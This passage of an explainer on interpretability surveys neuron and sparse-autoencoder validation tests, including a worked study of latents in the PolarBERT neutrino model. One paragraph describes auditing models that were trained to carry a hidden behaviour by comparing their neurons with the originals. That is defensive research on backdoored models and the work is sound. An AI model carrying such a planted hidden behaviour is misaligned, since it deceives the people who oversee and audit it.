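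Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at extreme activations. An earlier study of an image classifier found nearly the opposite. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on every image in a test set. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and calculated

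top impact = (sum of the sizes of the effects on the highest-ranked images) / (sum over all images)

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact.

| Highest-activating images | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last group of layers | Share of impact, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
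| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

A label based on a neuron's top 15 images describes inputs that account for about 0.3% of the neuron's impact. In one case, a neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a label based only on its strongest examples would have missed the animals.

Part of the disagreement with Goodfire may come from how Oikarinen and Weng measure effects. They add up the sizes of the effects and ignore their signs, so many tiny effects can outweigh a few large ones even if the tiny ones cancel out. For example, if ablation has an effect of 0.01 on each of the top 100 images and 0.0005, in either direction, on each of the other 49,900, the top 100 account for only 4% of the total. They also average each neuron's activation over the whole image and use zero ablation,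 which can exaggerate the importance of ordinary images if the neuron is moderately active on most of them.

The two groups also studied very different networks. Tigges and colleagues' sparsity test ranks neurons against each other on one token, while Oikarinen and Weng rank inputs for one neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on 1% of tokens and 2 on the rest, and most other neurons in its layer stay below 1. The sparsity test would keep this neuron on every token, but a label based on its top examples would cover only the 1%. Tigges and colleagues' finding about extreme activations is therefore better evidence for such labels than the 92.2% result is.

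Cammarata also notes that including weak activations tends to increase the number of related functions. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. A researcher can easily test whether this matters for a given unit, such as the contract unit, by ablating it only where its activation is below the labelling threshold, then only where it is above. If removing the weak activations harms the model's predictions 40% as much as removing all its activations, the label leaves out a substantial part of what the unit does.

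### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap (published through Anthropic, November 2026) start from a neuron's output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same list of numbers, w, to the running total, so it can fire on very different inputs and still make the same contribution.

Their best example is the neuron that adds "John" in text about both the password cracker and the Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, since software and scripture have little in common, but its output has the same function in both cases. In an account of the mechanism, two different sets of earlier neurons would drive it, and later layers would use its output to raise the probability of "John". If that account is correct, ablating the neuron should lower the probability of "John" in both contexts and have little effect on "Matthew" in a question about the first Gospel.

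The neuron also shows how a scan can look at the wrong end of the range. Neurons in Llama and Qwen models compute two weighted sums of their inputs, called gate and up, and their activation is

SiLU(gate) × up

where SiLU leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into nearly zero. If gate is 4 and up is −2, the activation is about −7.9, and the neuron adds −7.9 × w. In the "John" neuron, only negative activations occur when the gate is open. A researcher who sorts inputs from the highest activation down would see mainly inputs on which the gate is closed and the neuron contributes little.

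Shone and Dunlap interpreted these outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Unlike the logit lens, it uses gradients, averaged over many token positions, to estimate how later layers transform the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy gradients at some positions distort this average, and they describe an improved version that mostly discards them. Some of the tokens that the original lens lists for a neuron may therefore be noise.

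Using this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron may still fire on different subjects in different inputs, but each time it fires, its contribution usually has a single meaning, which is what a researcher needs to know to trace one prediction.

Another test moved neurons' outputs to other layers, a change the model never makes itself. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This result counts as evidence because the test could easily have failed. If each layer represented concepts in its own way, an output that meant "John" in layer 28 would have meant something else in layer 20.

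Single neurons were only small parts of most mechanisms. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. Ablating the "John" neuron might therefore lower the logit of "John" without changing the answer.

Interpreting outputs only by the words they promote can also miss other kinds of effect. Entropy neurons, for example, change the scale by which the model's final normalisation divides its activations, which makes the model more or less confident overall. They hardly change any particular token's logit directly.

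In their second article, Shone and Dunlap tested the method on models that someone had trained to have a hidden behaviour. Comparing neurons in these models with the same neurons in the original models helped an auditor find the behaviour. Such tests are valuable because the people who planted the behaviour can check the auditor's answer, and no one has to agree on what a clean neuron is. Neurons could also steer a model about as well as trained methods, though this is evidence only that the neurons can control the model's behaviour.

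### Structure in the data or in the computation?

A more basic objection to methods that split up activations, such as SAEs, is that they may find patterns in the text that the network never uses. Suppose a network represents a text's language and type separately, and later layers use each one on its own. The corpus contains English contracts, French contracts, English recipes and French recipes. An SAE could learn four latents, one for each combination, because then only one latent has to be active on each text instead of two.

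Suppose a network represents language and document type separately, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns one latent for each of four combinations, such as "French contract" and "French recipe". All four labels would be accurate, and ablating the "French contract" latent on a French contract would change the model's output, even though the network has no separate variable for French contracts. The connections to later layers would show this, because a neuron that produces French word endings would take equal input from the "French contract" and "French recipe" latents. If every French text in the corpus were a contract, the SAE might learn a single latent for both properties, and a researcher would need French recipes to discover that the network separates them.

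Cammarata's answer is to study neurons, which are part of the network rather than the product of a second model. That removes one source of error, but the useful unit may still be a combination of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, neurons gave a less complete and less interpretable account than principal components, the main directions in which activations vary. This is evidence that neurons are not the best units in that network. But principal components also come from activations alone, so the same objection applies to them.

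Bushnaq argues that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations at all. A small network illustrates the difficulty. It receives a number x and has three neurons, whose activations are ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). Its output is

ReLU(x) + 2 × ReLU(x − 1) + 2 × ReLU(x − 2)

For x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the output is 0, 1, 4 and 9. Each of the three neurons has a causal effect and an accurate label, such as "x is above 1". But the labels don't show that the neurons together compute the square of x on these inputs, because that depends on the output weights 1, 2 and 2, which can't be inferred from the activations alone.

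The account based on the three neurons and their weights correctly predicts that the network outputs 4 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 14 for x = 4. The claim that the network squares its input fits all four earlier observations but predicts 16 for x = 4.

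## The tests in order: one study followed from start to finish

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, applied most of the tests described so far to SAE latents from PolarBERT, a network that processes particle-physics data rather than text. They fixed the rule for each verdict before the corresponding held-out evaluation.

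### The model and its labels

IceCube is a neutrino telescope at the South Pole with 5,160 light sensors in a cubic kilometre of ice. When a neutrino interacts in the ice, the sensors record pulses of light. PolarBERT first learned to predict hidden sensors and the total charge of an event, which measures its brightness, and then to predict the neutrino's direction. It summarises each event in 256 numbers. A small network called the direction head predicts the direction from these numbers alone.

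Physics gives unusually clear labels because researchers can compute them from the event, whereas someone must judge whether a passage is a contract. A pulse is flagged "auxiliary" if no neighbouring sensor fired at about the same time. Such pulses are more likely to be noise. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues call an event clean if flagged pulses make up less than 5% of its pulses and less than 5% of its charge. The events are simulated, so researchers know the true direction.

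Many latents may match a label even when the label is measurable. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, ranked 22,528 latents from a fluid-flow model by how closely they followed enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid swirls. The best had a rank correlation of 0.85, but about 10% of all latents exceeded 0.30, a level that only 1% of random shuffles reached. One likely reason is that enstrophy changes gradually during a simulation, so any latent that drifts over time will correlate with it. Shuffling the time steps removes the drift and so sets the threshold too low.

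### From 1,024 latents to three

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues divided about a million events into five sets. They used 75% to train the SAE and 10% to choose its settings, both without concept labels. They used another 7% to find candidates, 6% to check them and 2% for interventions.

The SAE had 1,024 latents. To pass the first stage, a latent had to separate, with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.75, clean events from events dominated by flagged pulses. It also had to keep separating them after the researchers matched the two groups for pulse count, total charge, number of unflagged pulses and the two angles of the true direction. Without matching, a latent that responded only to brightness could pass, because clean events tend to be brighter.

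The researchers list the 13 leading latents for the two classes. Two met the rule, and the researchers kept a third as a secondary finding. The table shows these three and two that failed, with scores from the discovery events.

| Latent | Class it should detect | Share of events on which it fires | ROC-AUC | Lowest ROC-AUC after matching | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Clean | 13.9% | 0.913 | 0.818 | Kept |
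| 1006 | Clean | 8.7% | 0.698 | 0.699 | Kept as secondary |
| 195 | Mostly flagged | 49.3% | 0.832 | 0.827 | Kept |
| 946 | Clean | 1.4% | 0.601 | 0.510 | Rejected |
| 973 | Clean | 40.6% | 0.561 | 0.561 | Rejected as a detector |

Latent 946 would have looked convincing in a list of top examples. Clean events were 15.2 times as common among its top 1% as in the whole sample, almost the same as the 15.4 for latent 640. Its ROC-AUC is low partly because it rarely fires. A latent that fired on a fifth of clean events and on nothing else would score only 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the 0.75 rule excludes latents with low sensitivity, however specific they are. The matched comparison is stronger evidence against latent 946, because almost all of its separation disappeared.

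Latent 195 passed an easier version of the test, because the rule counted only the comparisons the researchers could run. They could not match events on the number of unflagged pulses, since that number almost determines an event's class.

The rule is also a weak test of specificity, because it compares two extreme classes and leaves out the events in between. By the published figures, clean events are 15.4 times as common in the top 1% as overall, so they can make up at most 1 / 15.4, or 6.5%, of all events. Latent 640 fires on 13.9% of events, so more than half of its firings must be on events outside the clean class. Many of those events may be nearly clean, since the 5% limits are sharp cut-offs on a continuous scale, but "clean" still describes the latent's strong activations better than its weak ones.

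The researchers then compared bright with dim events within the clean class, the physics equivalent of a crossed cue-and-concept design. Latent 640 separated the two with a ROC-AUC of 0.821, so the researchers labelled it "bright-clean" rather than "clean".

### Held-out events and other SAEs

On the events set aside for checking, all three latents scored above 0.75 after matching. Latent 640 fell from 0.911 before matching to 0.787 after, and latent 195 rose from 0.840 to 0.854. Latent 1006 was still below 0.75 before matching, at 0.694, but rose to 0.837 after.

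The researchers trained three more SAEs from different random starts, and the strong finding, latent 640, held up better than the weak one, latent 195. The counterpart of latent 640 passed in two of the SAEs and narrowly failed in the third, with a matched score of 0.740. Latent 195 had counterparts in only two, and both failed. The researchers also added flagged pulses to the events, which raised the activation of latent 195 and lowered that of latent 640, as expected from their labels.

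### Two heads, opposite results

The three latents went on to the intervention tests, which used the last 2% of events. A latent counted as causal for the direction head only if removing it raised the average error on the labelled class by at least 0.05°. Both this rise and the difference between the labelled and contrasting classes also had to be at least two standard deviations above the average for 20 matched controls.

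None of the three passed. Removing latent 640 raised the error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for its controls. Similar latents do not seem to have compensated for the removed ones, because the error fell by only 0.02° after the removal of 194 latents whose activation falls as the share of flagged pulses rises.

Latent 973 had failed as a detector, but setting it to zero raised the error by 15.0° on bright clean events. Its average activation rises with total charge, yet it hardly separates individual bright events from dim ones. Raising its activation above the natural value also made predictions worse, so the direction head does not use a higher value as a signal of brightness. The latent affects the output, but it is not a causal feature because it has no label that predicts the effect. A researcher who ran interventions only on well-labelled latents would have missed this effect.

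The null result for latent 640 has a weakness because the researchers measured the change in average error, which can be small even when every prediction moves, since some move closer to the truth. If every prediction started 20° from the true direction and moved 2° in a random direction, the average error would rise by only about 0.05°. The average angle between the old and new predictions would be a better measure.

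Other evidence does support the null result. The researchers trained more SAEs to preserve the direction head's output. Each had 6 to 16 latents that affected the predicted direction, but none of these latents passed validation for any physical concept tested.

The researchers then trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict how large the direction error would be. This served as a positive control, since bright, clean events should be easier to reconstruct. To pass, an intervention had to change the logarithm of 1 plus the predicted error in degrees by at least 0.02, and by clearly more than the controls did. Removing latent 640 raised that logarithm by 0.31, enough to turn a predicted error of 10° into about 14°. In all four SAEs, the effect was much larger than those of the controls.

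The evidence for the other two latents was weaker. Removing latent 195 lowered the logarithm by 0.059, but removing its counterparts in two other SAEs lowered it by less than 0.02. Removing latent 1006 together with latent 640 raised the effect only from 0.310 to 0.321, so latent 1006 seems to add little. Of the 1,024 latents, only latent 640 has good evidence for both its label and a matching effect, and only for one of the two heads, so any claim that a feature is causal has to specify which output it affects.

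### Comparison with supervised probes

A supervised probe can combine all 256 numbers and learns from labelled events, so it usually predicts a concept better than a single latent. A linear probe separated events with large and small direction errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed validation for direction error. Another probe explained 78% of the variation in how long an event's light lasts. The best single latent explained 36%, and it took 32 latents to reach 90% of what all the latents could explain together. So failing to find a latent for a concept doesn't mean the network lacks the information.

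The latents were not needed for practical prediction. When the researchers kept the fifth of events with the lowest predicted error, the median error was 3.15° with the second head and 3.41° with the probe, compared with 20.2° when they selected by total charge. Latent 640 can't rank the best fifth because it fires on only 14% of events. It is useful for identifying some of the information the second head uses.

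### What the missing checks would change

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers who make causal claims state how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. It is also useful to ask how a study's conclusions would change if a check it did not run were to fail.

Pulses have no wording to change, so a rewording test doesn't apply, but the matched comparisons and altered events check much of what it would. All five sets of events come from one simulation, so the study lacks a second source. According to *PolarBERT, a foundation model for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (Timiryasov, Tastet and Ruchayskiy, 2025), only the IceCube collaboration can publish studies that use its real data. The label for latent 640 is therefore confirmed only on simulated events, and whether it holds for the real detector is unknown.

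The study also doesn't compare PolarBERT with random networks. Total charge and the share of flagged pulses are simple totals over the input, so a network with random weights might preserve them too. The claim that PolarBERT learned to represent clean events depends on this comparison. Even without it, the finding that the second head uses latent 640 holds, because it doesn't matter how the information got into the latent.

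The researchers also did not trace how earlier layers turn pulses into latent 640's activation, or which of the second head's 128 hidden neurons respond to it. They describe that head as running through a "low-dimensional mechanism" because a single direction accounts for a median of 77% of its sensitivity on each event. This measures the head's sensitivity but doesn't explain how the head computes its answer, so latent 640 is at most a causal feature.

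### How many candidates survive in a language model

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives comparable numbers for text. The researchers labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent fired. In one layer of Pythia-160M, 3,772 of 6,144 latents fired at a usable rate, and for 1,263 of these the token was more than four times as common as usual. They tested the top 150 and could judge 93 of them. Ablation supported the label for 24% of those 93.

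Across four layers in two models, ablation supported 45% of 405 latents, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. Boosting latents where they were normally silent supported 65%, and 30% had support from neither intervention. Not all of these failures count against the latents, because in one layer the ablation test could not reliably detect real effects. In that layer, 93% of the positive controls, which ablated directions that should have affected the labelled token most, harmed that token less than other tokens.

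The researchers had also fixed their rules in advance, but made seven changes after seeing the first result. They list every change, and the gap between latents and controls was similar throughout: 39 percentage points before the changes and 45 after. Without the list, a reader could not tell whether the changes had produced the result.

### The tests, their costs and what a pass permits

Running quick tests first saves effort, since most candidates fail early. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) first applied the logit lens to 131,072 latents, which takes seconds. They then had a language model rate the resulting token lists, and steered only with the latents that remained.

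Researchers can also claim too much when a candidate passes a test. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The table therefore gives the strongest claim that passing each test supports, assuming the candidate also passed the tests above it. Failing a test is a reason to drop only the claim in that row, so a confirmed detector remains one even if it has no effect on the output. The costs are approximate, and the comparison with other SAEs applies only to latents.

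| Test, cheapest first | Error it rules out | Result that should end the inquiry | Strongest claim a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data, corrected for the number of candidates | A chance match | The unit scores no better than with shuffled labels | The unit is associated with the concept in this corpus |
| Random sample of firings | A label that fits only the top examples | Most firings fit neither this label nor a better one | When the unit fires in this corpus, the concept is usually present |
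| Independently found examples and near misses | A label that is too broad or too narrow | No revised label passes on fresh data | The label describes when the unit fires in this corpus |
| Second corpus | A dataset artefact | The unit misses the agreed firing rates, and a label limited to one kind of text is of no use | The label holds in every corpus tested |
| Crossed cue and concept, with paraphrases | A surface-cue artefact | Activation follows the cue when cue and concept come apart | The unit is a confirmed detector |
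| Ablation and patching with matched controls | A detector that the output does not depend on | The effect is no larger than the controls', even with likely backups removed, and a positive control works | Changing the unit changes this output on the prompts tested |
| Natural activation values, limits on later layers and unrelated outputs | An effect of an unnatural state or of general damage | The effect appears only at unnatural values, or unrelated outputs change as much | The unit is a causal feature for this output |
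| SAEs from other random starts | A latent peculiar to one training run | Most other SAEs have no counterpart that fires on the same inputs | The finding does not depend on one SAE |
| The same search in random networks | Credit for structure already in the input | Random networks contain equally good units | Training improved the network's detection of the concept |
| Tracing and cutting connections | A wrong account of what drives the unit or what uses its output | Cutting the proposed connection does not have the predicted effect | The unit is part of a mechanism for this behaviour on the inputs tested |
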